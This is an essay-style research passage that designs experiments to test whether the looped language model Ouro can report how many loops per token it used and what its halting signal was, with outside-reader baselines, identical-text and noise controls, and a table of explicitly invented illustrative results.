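An experimenter can change the number of loops without changing the model or the question. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) measures Ouro's accuracy this way, using the same weights with one, two, three or four loops per token. To test whether the model can report on its loops, an experimenter would also ask it about them at the end.

The experimenter would give Ouro a problem, let it answer with two, three or four loops per token, and then ask which number it had used. The test should exclude single-loop answers, which are so poor that the model could identify them from the text. Three and four loops are a good comparison because they are similarly accurate, with the larger Thinking model solving 75.6% of OlympiadBench problems with three and 76.4% with four. The model should always process the final question with four loops, so that differences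 in how well it understands the question don't affect the result. The experimenter should also vary the order of the options, in case the model prefers a particular number or letter.

For comparison, a separate language model would learn to predict the number of loops from the problem and the written answer. This model should be strong, because in Kirin's experiments a simple word-based classifier did worse than the probe on the first set of questions, while one of the fine-tuned models matched the probe. If Ouro identifies the number of loops no better than the separate model does, Ouro may be relying on its own text.

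A second version would remove the textual clues. The experimenter would force the model to process exactly the same written answer in all three conditions, so that only the internal computation differed. An outside reader could then do no better than one in three. Some invented results show how the two versions work together:

| Ouro, own text | Outside reader, own text | Ouro, identical text | Likely explanation |
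|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50% | 33% | Ouro does not report its loops, even from clues in its text |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | Ouro infers the number from its text |
| 55% | 50% | 45% | Ouro has some internal information about its loops |

The second row would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan but not Lindsey. The third would satisfy Lindsey's first three requirements, at least for some answers.

For the identical-text version, the experimenter has to make the model actually skip loops and fill the gaps in its stored keys and values. The released code would be a useful control. It stores the same keys and values whichever loop it selects, so any score above chance would mean the experiment has a fault.

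Another control should test whether the model is counting loops or detecting damage. Two loops leave less refined states than four, and a model might answer "two" whenever its states are unusual. The experimenter could run all four loops but add enough noise to make the states about as poor as they are after two. A model that answered "two" would then be detecting poor states rather than reporting how many loops had run. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes a similar distinction by asking models whether a disturbance was injected and where. The model has written nothing beforehand from which it could infer the answer, and the study identifies internal components that affect whether it reports a disturbance and which position it names.

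To test whether a model can report its halting signal, an experimenter would need to ask about something other than the number of loops, because the signal is a value such as 0.8 after loop 2. Ouro's halting unit learned to detect improvement, so the experimenter could ask whether more processing would have changed the answer. To pass this test, the model's replies should predict the halting signal at the answer token better than an outside reader can from the text. Even then, the model would be reporting on the information that the halting unit takes as input, not on the signal itself.

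A model that hasn't been trained to report its loops would probably fail all of these tests, because little of its training text describes loops and nothing rewarded it for tracking them. Failure would therefore show only that the model doesn't report its loops by default. The experimenter could then train it with the correct loop counts on some problems and test it on others. Success on identical text would show that the part of the model that produces words can access the internal trace, although the training might have created that access.

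The trained model might also have learned only to translate one kind of state into the word "two" and another into "four". Lindsey's fourth requirement excludes this kind of translation. A stricter test would use a question the training did not cover, such as which of two earlier answers took more loops. To answer, the model would have to retain something about both runs and compare them.
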